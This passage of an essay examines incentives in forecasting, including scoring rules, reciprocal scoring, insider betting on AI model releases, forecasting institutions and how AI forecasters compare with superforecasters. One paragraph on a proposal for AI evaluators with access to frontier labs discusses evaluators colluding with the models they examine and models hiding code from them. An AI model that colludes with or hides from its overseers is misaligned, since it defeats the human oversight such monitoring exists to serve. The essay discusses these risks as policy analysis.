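where the score is 1 minus the Brier score, so that higher is better. In the contest above, the first forecaster would expect a 50.5% chance of winning by honestly saying 80%, and 49.9% by saying 91%.

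The drawback is that the worse forecaster wins nearly half the time. Witkowski and colleagues therefore propose holding a separate lottery for each question and giving the prize to whoever wins the most lotteries. The best forecaster is almost sure to win if there are enough independent questions, but this can take a very large number of them. Take two forecasters whose long-run Brier scores are 0.18 and 0.20, as in the earlier example. The better one has a 51% chance of winning each lottery, and would need about 6,800 questions to have a 95% chance of winning the prize. Comparing their total scores would give the better forecaster the same chance with about 150 questions, provided that both reported honestly. An organization that can afford to pay everyone by score would be better off doing so than holding a contest.

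### Payments that come late or never

At 4.5% interest, $1 in ten years is worth about 64 cents today. A contract that pays $1 in ten years if an event happens is worth 64 cents to someone certain it will happen, and 45 cents to someone who thinks it has a 70% chance. Anyone who reads the contract's price as a probability will think traders are much less confident than they are.

Dividing the price by 0.64 would correct for interest, but traders also have little reason to fix mistakes in long-term markets. If a contract costs 10 cents when the true probability is 5%, a trader can bet against the event by paying 90 cents for a contract that pays $1 if it doesn't happen. The expected payment is 95 cents, a gain of less than 6% over ten years, while a safe investment at 4.5% a year would gain 55%. The price can therefore stay wrong for years even if every trader knows it is wrong. An exchange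 could give traders more reason to correct it by paying interest on the money they have tied up.

Interest won't help with human extinction, because nobody would be left to collect. A contract that pays out on extinction is therefore worthless to any buyer, however likely they think extinction is. Paying forecasters by a scoring rule has the same problem. A forecaster who believes extinction has a 10% chance, and says so, gets a Brier score of 0.01 if humanity survives, while one who says 0% gets a perfect 0. If humanity goes extinct, nobody will be left to pay either of them, so both would earn most by forecasting 0%.

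Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022) conclude in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk* that ordinary forecasting tournaments are poorly suited to questions about existential risk, because feedback is slow and it is hard to find short-run results that are informative about the long run. They propose also scoring people on how well they predict other forecasters' judgments.

### Paying forecasters to predict each other

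*Reciprocal Scoring* (Karger, Monrad and colleagues, 2021) describes a way to pay forecasters without waiting for the outcome. An organizer recruits people with good track records, divides them into two groups that can't communicate with each other, and pays each person according to how close their forecast is to the other group's median. If each group expects the other to forecast as accurately as it can, its members can best predict the other's median by doing the same.

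People can also match each other without doing any work. In one of the paper's examples, three forecasters have to estimate how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. They could all say zero, all say 100 million after a quick search, or all say 500 million after careful modeling, and in each case they would all earn the full prize. But if they all know that at least one of them will do the careful modeling, the others have to do it too in order to match.

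Karger and colleagues analyzed forecasts that 1,284 online participants made in June 2021. The participants answered ten questions about things like covid cases, the weather and oil prices at the end of the month. One group competed for $100 prizes for accuracy, another competed to come closest to the forecasts of a panel of superforecasters, and a third knew that the researchers would choose the winners at random. The first two groups were about equally accurate, and both did better than the third. On a second measure, which covered participants' whole range of estimates instead of only the middle one, the group predicting the superforecasters did slightly worse than the group competing for accuracy.

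But the superforecasters were themselves competing for accuracy, on questions that would resolve within weeks. The experiment therefore shows that people will look for the truth to match experts who are also looking for it. It didn't test whether two groups trying to match each other would look for the truth if neither would ever learn the answer.

A second study came closer to that situation. In August 2020, two teams of proven forecasters estimated how many Americans would die of covid as things stood, under each of 11 policies, and under each of two combinations of policies. They earned bonuses for matching the other team's median. The teams ranked the policies similarly, with a correlation of 0.83, where 1 would be perfect agreement.

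They also made the same mistake of forecasting too few deaths. Their median forecast for 2020 was 280,000 deaths, but almost 379,000 people died. For 2021 they expected about 110,000 deaths, but there were nearly three times as many by the end of September. Other projections for 2020 had been similar, so the teams may have forecast as well as anyone could, but their agreement was not evidence that they were right.

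The forecasters' policy rankings are harder to check. A later European study supported their low opinion of a ban on gatherings of more than 50 people. They thought a three-week stay-at-home order would save more lives than any other single policy, but several later studies found only weak evidence for such orders. The order they considered was stricter than most that American governments imposed, which may explain the difference. Of the 19 forecasters who completed a survey afterwards, seven said they had sometimes reported something other than their true beliefs.

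A forecaster who knows a fact that the other group doesn't will earn more by ignoring it. Karger and colleagues answer that large groups miss very little. If each of 50 people has a 10% chance of finding an obscure article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5%. But a group that size can still miss company secrets. If each person has a 0.1% chance of knowing about an unreleased AI model, there is a 95% chance that nobody in the group knows.

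Reciprocal scoring also rewards forecasters for sharing a mistake. In the 2022 tournament, the median superforecaster gave a 2.3% chance to the gold-medal result that AI achieved at the 2025 Mathematical Olympiad. Under reciprocal scoring, a forecaster who thought the chance was 40% but expected the others to say about 2% would have earned the most by saying about 2% too. Well-known estimates make this problem worse, as shared numbers do in Morris and Shin's model. If a famous survey puts the risk of extinction at 3%, forecasters can match each other by staying close to 3%.

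Karger and colleagues suggest precautions such as asking outside judges to rate the forecasters' explanations and keeping team membership secret so that friends can't collude. These may make people work harder and cheat less, but they can't expose an error that both groups make.

People can also misread forecasts of other people's judgments. In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute gave its expert panel, LEAP, descriptions of slow, moderate and rapid AI progress, and asked what percentage of the panel would choose each as the best match for reality at the end of 2030. The average expert predicted that 23% of the panel would choose rapid progress, and LEAP's first report presented this as a 23% chance of rapid progress.

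Readers pointed out that a share of votes is not a probability. An expert who is certain that progress will be moderate, but expects a quarter of the panel to call it rapid, would answer 25%. So would an expert who sees a 25% chance that the whole panel will call it rapid and a 75% chance that no one will. The institute corrected the report, which now says that the average expert expects 23% of the panel to choose the rapid scenario. The vote lets the institute settle a question about a vague scenario, but the institute can't recover the experts' probabilities from their answers.

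### Warnings that people act on

Some forecasts change the outcome. For example, a forecaster might see a 40% chance that criminals will use AI to shut down a city's electricity next year. If the forecaster tells the power company that the chance is 20% or more, the company will install new defenses that reduce it to 5%. If the forecaster gives a lower number, the company will do nothing and the chance will stay at 40%. Any number the forecaster gives the company will therefore be wrong.

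If a forecaster warns of a 40% chance of an attack on a city, the attack probably won't happen. If it doesn't, the forecaster will get a Brier score of 0.16, and critics may call the warning a false alarm even if it prevented the attack.

The Brier score no longer rewards honesty here. The forecaster gets the best expected score, 0.07, by saying exactly 20%, even though they don't believe that is the chance of an attack with or without the defenses. Saying 40% gives an expected score of 0.17, and saying anything below 20% gives more than 0.28. The forecaster scores best with the lowest forecast that triggers the defenses because the defenses make the outcome easier to predict.

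A pair of conditional forecasts solves much of this problem. The forecaster can say 40% without the defenses and 5% with them, and both statements remain true whatever the company does. The organizer scores the forecast whose condition came true and discards the other. But someone who wants the company to buy the defenses can exaggerate and say 90% without them, and if the company buys them, that forecast is never scored. A company could discourage this by making a few of its decisions at random, so that either forecast might be scored. Random decisions may be acceptable for minor precautions, but hardly for safeguards against a catastrophe.

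Even honest and accurate conditional forecasts can mislead people about cause and effect, as in the earlier example of AI testing laws. Prediction markets can produce the same kind of forecast by refunding all bets if the condition isn't met. Karger and colleagues use the example of a mask mandate.

Suppose a severe wave of disease, which would kill 400,000 people, is as likely as a mild one, which would kill 200,000. A mandate would prevent a tenth of the deaths in either case, and the government will impose one in 80% of severe waves and 20% of mild ones. Well-informed traders would correctly expect 324,000 deaths if there is a mandate and 240,000 if there isn't. An official who took the difference between their prices as the effect of the mandate would conclude that it kills 84,000 people.

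Karger and colleagues would instead ask how many people would die if the government imposed the mandate immediately, with everything else unchanged. But if the government does nothing, nobody will observe the answer, so they turned to reciprocal scoring. Metaculus has tried ordinary conditional questions, but Dan Schwarz writes in Asterisk that the people who might use the answers haven't adopted them.

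### Employees who know the answer

The people best able to predict an AI company's next model usually work there, and public prediction markets offer them money for what they know. Gizmodo's *The Great Insider Trading Reckoning Reportedly Hits OpenAI* reports that the markets have courted insiders on the grounds that their bets provide a "signal".

At least one OpenAI employee seems to have used inside information to bet on prediction markets. Early in 2026, a senior executive told staff that the company had dismissed someone for using its confidential information in connection with prediction markets, according to a Wired report quoted in Slashdot's *OpenAI Fires an Employee For Prediction Market Insider Trading*. OpenAI didn't name the employee or describe the bets. Gizmodo also reports 77 suspicious bets from 60 accounts, some of them on the release dates of GPT-5 and the video generator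 Sora. In December 2025, The Information found that four accounts had made more than $13,000 between them by betting that OpenAI would release a new model by December 13. OpenAI released GPT-5.2 on December 11. Some of these suspicious bets may simply have been correct guesses.

In the largest case, American prosecutors charged a Google software engineer with fraud and money laundering on May 27, 2026. They allege that the engineer risked about $2.75 million on Polymarket in late 2025 and made $1.2 million by using confidential company data (U.S. Attorney's Office, Southern District of New York, *Google Employee Charged With Insider Trading*). Fortune (2026) reports that these bets were about search trends, not AI models. But Gizmodo's *Polymarket User Accused of $1 Million Insider Trade on Google Search Markets* reports that the same account had earlier won more than $150,000 by picking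 the exact day Google launched its Gemini 3.0 model. The prosecutors' announcement doesn't mention that bet.

The law firm Debevoise's *DOJ and CFTC Bring First-Ever Prediction Markets Insider Trading Charge* (2026) calls the Google case the first prediction-market insider trading case against an employee of a public company. Prosecutors had charged a soldier the previous month with betting on classified military information, and the Google case confirms that they think the law covers company secrets too. Many employers have been slower to respond. Semafor contacted more than 100 companies, law firms, banks and other organizations and found that few had explicit rules on prediction markets, though OpenAI had updated its policy to ban bets on confidential information.

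Bans on insider betting make prices less accurate, since an insider's bet moves the price toward the truth. But the public gains little from learning a few days early that GPT-5.2 is coming. An early warning that a new model could help people make weapons would be more useful, but a market price would also alert anyone who wanted to use the model that way. Insiders profit at the expense of other traders, who may stop betting if they expect to lose. The price would then reflect little except what insiders chose to reveal.

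An employee may also be able to influence the outcome. Someone who has bet that a model will be released by a certain date has a reason not to report a safety problem that would delay it. A company could learn what its staff know by collecting their forecasts confidentially and paying them according to their Brier scores, in amounts too small to tempt anyone to hide a problem. This would protect the company's secrets, but outsiders would learn nothing.

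## Institutions that keep forecasts accurate

Paying forecasters by their scores achieves little in an organization that doesn't care about the scores. But in some fields, forecasts have improved for decades or stayed accurate for years, and studying the institutions around them may show what makes buyers care about accuracy.

### Hurricanes and rain

The National Hurricane Center, the US office that warns of tropical storms, forecasts each storm's position and wind speed up to five days ahead, and issues new forecasts every six hours. After the season, it compares the forecasts with what the storms did. *Forecast Verification Report 2025 Hurricane Season* (Cangialosi, Martinez and colleagues, 2026) reports that the center's 240 Atlantic forecasts in 2025 missed a storm's position by an average of 20 nautical miles at 12 hours ahead and 162 at five days. Errors one to three days ahead have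 fallen by about 75% over the past couple of decades.

A quiet season with predictable storms could also produce small errors, so the center calculates its skill as

100 × (baseline error − forecast error) / baseline error.

The baseline is a simple model that predicts a storm's path from how storms usually move and how this one is moving now, without using data on the current state of the atmosphere. For forecasts two days ahead, the center's skill in 2025 was 72%, meaning that it missed by 28 miles where the simple model would miss by 100. The center repeats this test, which Kenneth Arrow's weather group failed, every year and publishes the result.

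Forecasters can't improve their record afterwards. If they issue a special update between regular forecasts, the original forecast still counts. The National Hurricane Center (2026) also publishes a file of individual forecast errors going back to 1970. Its annual review includes bad results, such as larger than usual errors in its forecasts of Atlantic wind speeds in 2025. It also shows that a Google DeepMind model predicted Atlantic storm tracks slightly more accurately than the official forecasts up to three days ahead. The center first used AI models in its daily work in the 2025 season.

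Publishing the errors probably isn't the main reason they shrank, since satellites and computers also improved greatly. But the scores showed the center which new models were worth using.

Rain forecasts show that fast feedback isn't enough to keep forecasts accurate. *Verification of The Weather Channel Probability of Precipitation Forecasts* (Bickel and Kim, 2008) found that the American television network overstated the probability of rain overall, especially in the warm months. *Comparing NWS PoP Forecasts to Third-Party Providers* (Bickel, Floehr and Kim, 2011) examined almost 13 million forecasts from three providers. In the cool months, The Weather Channel's one-day-ahead forecasts gave rain an average probability of 24.8%, and it rained 21.6% of the time. Those from the government's National Weather Service gave an average of 20.1%, and it rained 21.8% of the time. In most cases,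 the channel did not improve on the government's forecasts.

Olson (2014) suggests in *Accuracy of three major weather forecasting services* that the bias exists because people notice when rain spoils a day that was supposed to be dry. Someone who carries an umbrella for nothing is less likely to complain. A broadcaster can therefore benefit from overstating the chance of rain, even though it learns every day whether it was right. The bias was small, though, and in the later data The Weather Channel's forecasts were slightly too dry across all periods combined, so fear of complaints can't explain all its errors.

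### Budgets and interest rates

Finance ministries forecast growth and tax revenue to decide how much the government can spend, so a high forecast helps a minister who wants to spend more. *Over-optimism in Forecasts by Official Budget Agencies and Its Implications* (Frankel, 2011) compared official forecasts from 33 countries with the results. The forecasts were too optimistic on average, and more so during booms. Governments overestimated their budget balance by about 0.2% of GDP one year ahead and about 1.5% three years ahead.

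Limits on deficits seem to have made government forecasts more biased. Euro area countries are supposed to keep their deficits below 3% of GDP, and Frankel found that their forecasts were more biased than other countries'. A government about to break the limit can cut spending or raise its growth forecast, and raising the forecast is easier. Any rule that restricts an AI company when a forecast reaches some level would create the same temptation to change the forecast.

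Around 2000, Chile introduced budget rules under which panels of independent experts estimate the economy's trend growth and the long-run price of copper, the country's main export. The government bases its spending on their estimates. Frankel found that Chile's official forecasts were not too optimistic, even in booms. But Chile is one country, and copper prices rose so much in the years after it introduced the rules that almost any revenue forecast would have looked cautious. Frankel and Jesse Schreger later found less bias in euro countries where an independent body made the budget forecasts, though those countries may have been more careful with money to begin with.

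Making forecasters independent removes a motive to exaggerate but doesn't prevent honest mistakes. Britain moved its official budget forecasts from the Treasury to the independent Office for Budget Responsibility in 2010. For years the office expected productivity growth to recover, and it didn't lower its forecast much until 2017.

The Bank of England was independent and had a long public record, but its forecasts still failed badly. In November 2021 it expected inflation to peak at about 5% the following spring, but inflation reached 11.1% in October 2022. The Bank asked Ben Bernanke, a former head of the US Federal Reserve, to review its forecasting. His 2024 review found that the Bank's forecasts had become less accurate, but that other central banks and British forecasters had done about as badly. Few of them had foreseen how far energy prices would rise around Russia's invasion of Ukraine.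 Bernanke also found that the Bank used outdated software and relied too much on a single central forecast.

The Bank accepted all 12 of Bernanke's recommendations, which included examining its past errors more systematically. It has since published alternative scenarios alongside its main forecast. It has made about a dozen quarterly forecasts since the review, far too few to show whether its accuracy has improved.

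### Canadian intelligence and British railways

In *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence* (2014), David Mandel and Alan Barnes scored 1,514 forecasts from Canadian intelligence reports. The analysts were well calibrated and good at distinguishing events that would happen from those that wouldn't. Their main fault was underconfidence, whereas Tetlock's experts were overconfident. An underconfident analyst might give a 75% chance to events that happen 90% of the time.

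The analysts were most underconfident about the forecasts that mattered most for policy. Fear of blame could explain this, since confident mistakes on important subjects are the easiest to criticize. But forecasts shaped by such fear can still be useful, because a reader who knows the pattern can correct for it. Mandel and Barnes removed much of the underconfidence by adjusting the probabilities. However, the analysts largely chose what to forecast, and many of the questions may have been easy.

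Transport planners can similarly correct their estimates using the record of comparable projects. In 2004, guidance for Britain's transport department recommended adding 40% to the estimated cost of a railway for an even chance of staying within budget, and 57% for an 80% chance.

It is hard to say whether this worked, because adding 40% to every budget makes overruns smaller even if the railways cost as much as before. Sponsors can also cancel the correction by reducing their estimates by 29%, since 0.71 × 1.4 ≈ 1. In one of the first uses of the method, reviewers raised the estimate for an Edinburgh tram line from £320 million to about £400 million, which was supposed to have an 80% chance of being enough. The line that opened ten years later, over much the same route, cost at least £776 million. Inflation explains part of the difference, and such a budget should fall short one time in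 five, but a shortfall this large suggests that the comparison projects were too different from the tram line.

### What the successful cases share

The hurricane center has a complete record, learns the outcome within days, and has no stake in a storm's path. People who use its forecasts can lose their homes or lives if a forecast is wrong. Television viewers lose only a little when a rain forecast is wrong, and finance ministers may have left office before a three-year forecast proves wrong.

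None of this proves that the institutions caused the accuracy. An agency with good forecasts has less to fear from publishing its scores, so accuracy may lead to openness as much as the reverse. The best evidence of cause is the randomized tournament described earlier, in which accountability for results improved accuracy, but the forecasters were volunteers rather than finance ministry staff.

Complete records may not remove every bias either. EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026) describes an analysis of about one million resolved questions from four forecasting platforms. The forecast probabilities generally matched how often events happened, but they were systematically biased in some high-stakes areas.

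### Scoring AI companies from outside

AI companies could publish forecasts of their own progress and let outsiders score them. Outsiders now mostly score what company leaders say in public. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) counted one success among five settled predictions, but the site deliberately picks the loudest predictions, which are probably less accurate than the rest. The hurricane center's method would be fairer. An outside body could ask every company the same 50 questions each quarter, keep the original answers when a company revises them, and compare the answers with a simple extrapolation of current trends.

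The main objection is that companies can influence the outcomes they forecast, as OpenAI could with its research intern, whereas the hurricane center can't affect hurricanes. Companies could keep their secrets by giving the forecasts to an auditor, who would publish them after the outcomes were known. Scoring the estimates that the EU's Code of Practice already requires would be a small additional step.

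RAND recommends giving independent forecasters access to unreleased models, and such forecasters would have less reason to shade their answers. Companies sometimes grant this kind of access, as Anthropic did for METR's review of its risk report. But Anthropic chose its reviewer, and reviewers who hope to be invited back have a reason to be lenient. A legal right of access would reduce this problem, although reviewers would still depend on the company to show them everything relevant.

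### Forecasts that trigger action

Even an accurate forecast may change nothing if an official has to defend every decision to act on it. Disaster relief agencies have avoided this problem by agreeing in advance what they will do if a forecast passes a certain level. In July 2020, flood forecasts for Bangladesh passed the agreed level, and a United Nations emergency fund released about $5 million before the water peaked. Families each received the equivalent of about $53. Researchers later found that these families were 36% less likely to go a day without eating during the flood than similar families who had not received the money.

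A government could set up a similar fund for AI, to pay for stronger defenses at hospitals and power companies once forecasters gave a high enough probability to a serious AI-assisted cyberattack. Its trigger would be harder to test than one for floods, because relief agencies can use decades of river records to see how often a flood trigger would have given false alarms, and there are no such records for attacks by AI systems that don't exist yet.

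*Conditional Regulation of Frontier AI with Automated Insider Forecasts* (Abaluck, 2026) proposes a more ambitious trigger. A government agency or its contractor would build several AI forecasting systems and give them read-only access to every frontier AI company's code, training runs and research notes. These "evaluators" would estimate the probability of specific disasters over the next 1, 3, 6 and 12 months if the company went ahead with its plans. If the estimates rose too high, the company would have to pause development. It could resume once the estimated risk of resuming had stayed low for a fixed period.

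The questions would be as precise as those on a prediction market. In Abaluck's example, evaluators estimate the chance that, if OpenAI releases a model called GPT-7 before June 1, 2028, without certain biological safeguards, people with access to it will cause an incident that kills at least a million people within the following year. Asking what will happen if the release goes ahead avoids the problem of warnings that prevent the event they predict. Regulators could also act before a model demonstrated a dangerous ability, whereas existing safety frameworks often call for action only afterward.

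Abaluck proposes several safeguards in case the companies or their models try to defeat the system. To make it harder for an evaluator to collude with the model it is examining, the agency would use evaluators from different developers, without the companies knowing which ones. The evaluators would run on isolated computers and send out only probabilities and sealed explanations. Companies that hid information would face fines, loss of permission to train models, or prosecution. Abaluck admits that nobody can entirely prevent an AI model from hiding code from the evaluators.

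The most serious objection is that nobody could check the forecasts that matter. Abaluck wants to test the evaluators on frequent events such as model release dates, benchmark scores and minor security incidents. But in the 2022 tournament, accuracy on short-run questions didn't show whose estimates of long-run risk to trust. If a forecast caused a pause, nobody could score it either, so an evaluator could exaggerate the danger of every release with little risk of being caught.

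Random errors could also set off the trigger. Abaluck suggests the headline figure might be the largest of several risks. Suppose there are five risks, and each month error alone has an independent 5% chance of pushing each estimate over the limit. The chance of a false alarm in a given month is 1 − 0.95⁵ ≈ 23%. If errors are also independent from month to month, the chance of at least one false alarm in a year is about 95%. Requiring the figure to stay high for several weeks would prevent many false alarms but also delay the response to a real danger.

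The proposal also doesn't settle where the limit should be. Abaluck thinks a 10% chance of human extinction within a year would clearly require immediate action, but leaves lower thresholds to further analysis. Abaluck acknowledges that the forecasts show some action is needed, but not which action would help.

### How accurate AI forecasters are

The proposal depends on AI systems that can forecast well. In June 2026 Abaluck judged that the best language models were about as accurate as the median member of the public and still worse than superforecasters. Specialized systems, which run searches and combine several models' answers, had done better.

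The Forecasting Research Institute runs ForecastBench, a continuing test in which AI systems forecast events that haven't happened yet. Half of the score comes from questions generated from data such as share prices, and half from questions on forecasting platforms. Bastani, Kučinskas and Reynolds reported in *LLMs Are Closing the Gap on Human Superforecasters* that superforecasters still held first place early in 2026. By July, several systems' scores were statistically indistinguishable from the superforecasters', according to the institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench*. The best of these systems, from Cassi AI, was also the first named system to rank above the superforecasters on the platform questions.

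Harford (2026) reported in *AI can forecast the future. Should we let it?* that in October the superforecasters scored 68.9, the best AI system 68.8 and an ordinary person 62.8. The scale is 100 × (1 − √Brier score), adjusted for question difficulty. A forecaster who always says 50% gets 50, and a perfect one gets 100. The three scores correspond to Brier scores of about 0.097, 0.097 and 0.138.

This success came earlier than forecasters expected. In a survey published in February 2026, the median superforecaster expected AI to beat the superforecasters' ForecastBench score by 2028, and the median expert expected this by 2030, according to Good Judgment's *What Superforecasters Actually Said About ForecastBench*.

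Good Judgment, a company that sells superforecasters' work, disputes that the test measures what its forecasters can do. Its *Not So Fast* points out that the human score dates from July 2024, when superforecasters worked largely alone and made few updates. AI systems now answer different questions, so the comparison relies on the adjustment for difficulty, which the institute says becomes less reliable over time. The human score also gives only 57 resolved platform questions as much total weight as 521 data questions, according to *The copier line*, an analysis of the benchmark. Under the assumptions used earlier, the smallest difference in Brier score that 57 questions can reliably detect is about 0.056. The superforecasters scored only 0.060 on those questions, so a system could be much better or worse than them without the results reliably showing it.

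Good Judgment also suspects that AI systems copy prediction markets. When the institute showed GPT-4.5 the market prices, GPT-4.5's forecasts had a correlation of 0.994 with them. This may not matter to a buyer who wants a good election forecast, but a firm that asks whether its own product will be late has no market price for the system to copy.

Metaculus's tests avoid the problem of the old human score, because teams of ten top human forecasters, called Pros, and ten of the best AI systems answer the same questions in the same season. The results come from Wilson (2026), in *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*:

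| Season | AI team's score against the Pros | Statistically clear win for the Pros |
|---|---|---|
| Third quarter of 2024 | −11.3 | Yes |
| Fourth quarter of 2024 | −8.9 | No |
| First quarter of 2025 | −17.7 | Yes |
| Second quarter of 2025 | −20.0 | Yes |
| Spring 2026 | −1.25 | No |
| Summer 2026 | −0.26 | No |

On a yes-or-no question, the score is 100 times the natural logarithm of the ratio of the AI team's probability for the actual outcome to the Pros' probability for it. A score of −20 means the AI team's probability was about 18% lower than the Pros', and −0.26 means it was about 0.3% lower. Good Judgment cited the Pros' large lead in its reply to the Forecasting Research Institute before Metaculus published the 2026 results. Individual Pros still took the top four places in the summer.

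On ordinary questions that resolve within months, the best AI systems are now about as accurate as the best people. Robert de Neufville, a forecaster, changed his mind a year after writing that language models couldn't compete. In *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), he describes an AI agent reading Ethiopian election results in Amharic for a single question, and says such a system can do a week of his research in half an hour. He works with the company that makes the agent, so he knows it well but has a stake in its success.

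AI forecasters do less well on the questions that matter most for AI policy. *The AI Forecasting Agenda* (Alexander, 2026) reports that when the Forecasting Research Institute tested conditional forecasts about a year earlier, AI systems did significantly worse than on ordinary questions. Conditional regulation would rely on such forecasts. The institute is now testing AI systems on a computer strategy game, because researchers can reload a saved game, change one decision and see what changes. AI forecasters, like human ones, have also underestimated AI progress. In the summer of 2026, top human and AI forecasters gave only a 5% chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem that year.

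### What cheap forecasts will reveal

A team of superforecasters costs thousands of dollars and takes weeks, according to Alexander. In a 2025 survey of people who built AI forecasters for Metaculus's tournaments, the most successful builders spent about $1.40 a question. At that price, the bicycle firm discussed earlier could ask 100 questions a month for under $1,700 a year, while better sales forecasts might save it $5,000 to $18,000. If cost kept firms from using accurate forecasts, we should now see them start using many more, including forecasts of their own projects.

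If managers mainly fear a record that shows they were warned, their use of forecasts should rise only on questions where nobody inside the organization could be blamed. A firm would ask about elections, oil prices and its competitors, but not publish the chance that its own product will be late. Managers might also ask an AI system for forecasts and keep the answers to themselves. Widespread private use with no official record would be strong evidence for this explanation, though it would be hard for outsiders to observe.

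The early examples mostly concern outside events. Bright Line Watch, a group of political scientists who monitor American democracy, presents forecasts from three AI companies alongside those of experts and the Metaculus community in *July 2026 AI forecasts and rationales* (2026). Traders, who bear their own losses, have also been quick to try AI. In *The AI Superforecasters Are Here*, Alexander repeats a founder's account of an AI system that turned $35 into $2 million on Kalshi in seven months, though people whose systems lost money are less likely to share their results. Both explanations predict this kind of use, so neither example helps to choose between them.

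Low use of AI forecasts would not prove that managers fear accountability either. Harford argues that forecasting is often valuable because it makes experts and decision-makers think through the possibilities together, a benefit they lose if a machine just gives them a number. De Neufville thinks a single probability is of little use without the reasons for it and an idea of what would change it. AI systems can also supply reasons cheaply. If a firm welcomed those reasons for decisions about its competitors but refused them for its own projects, it would be hard to explain the difference by anything except fear of accountability.
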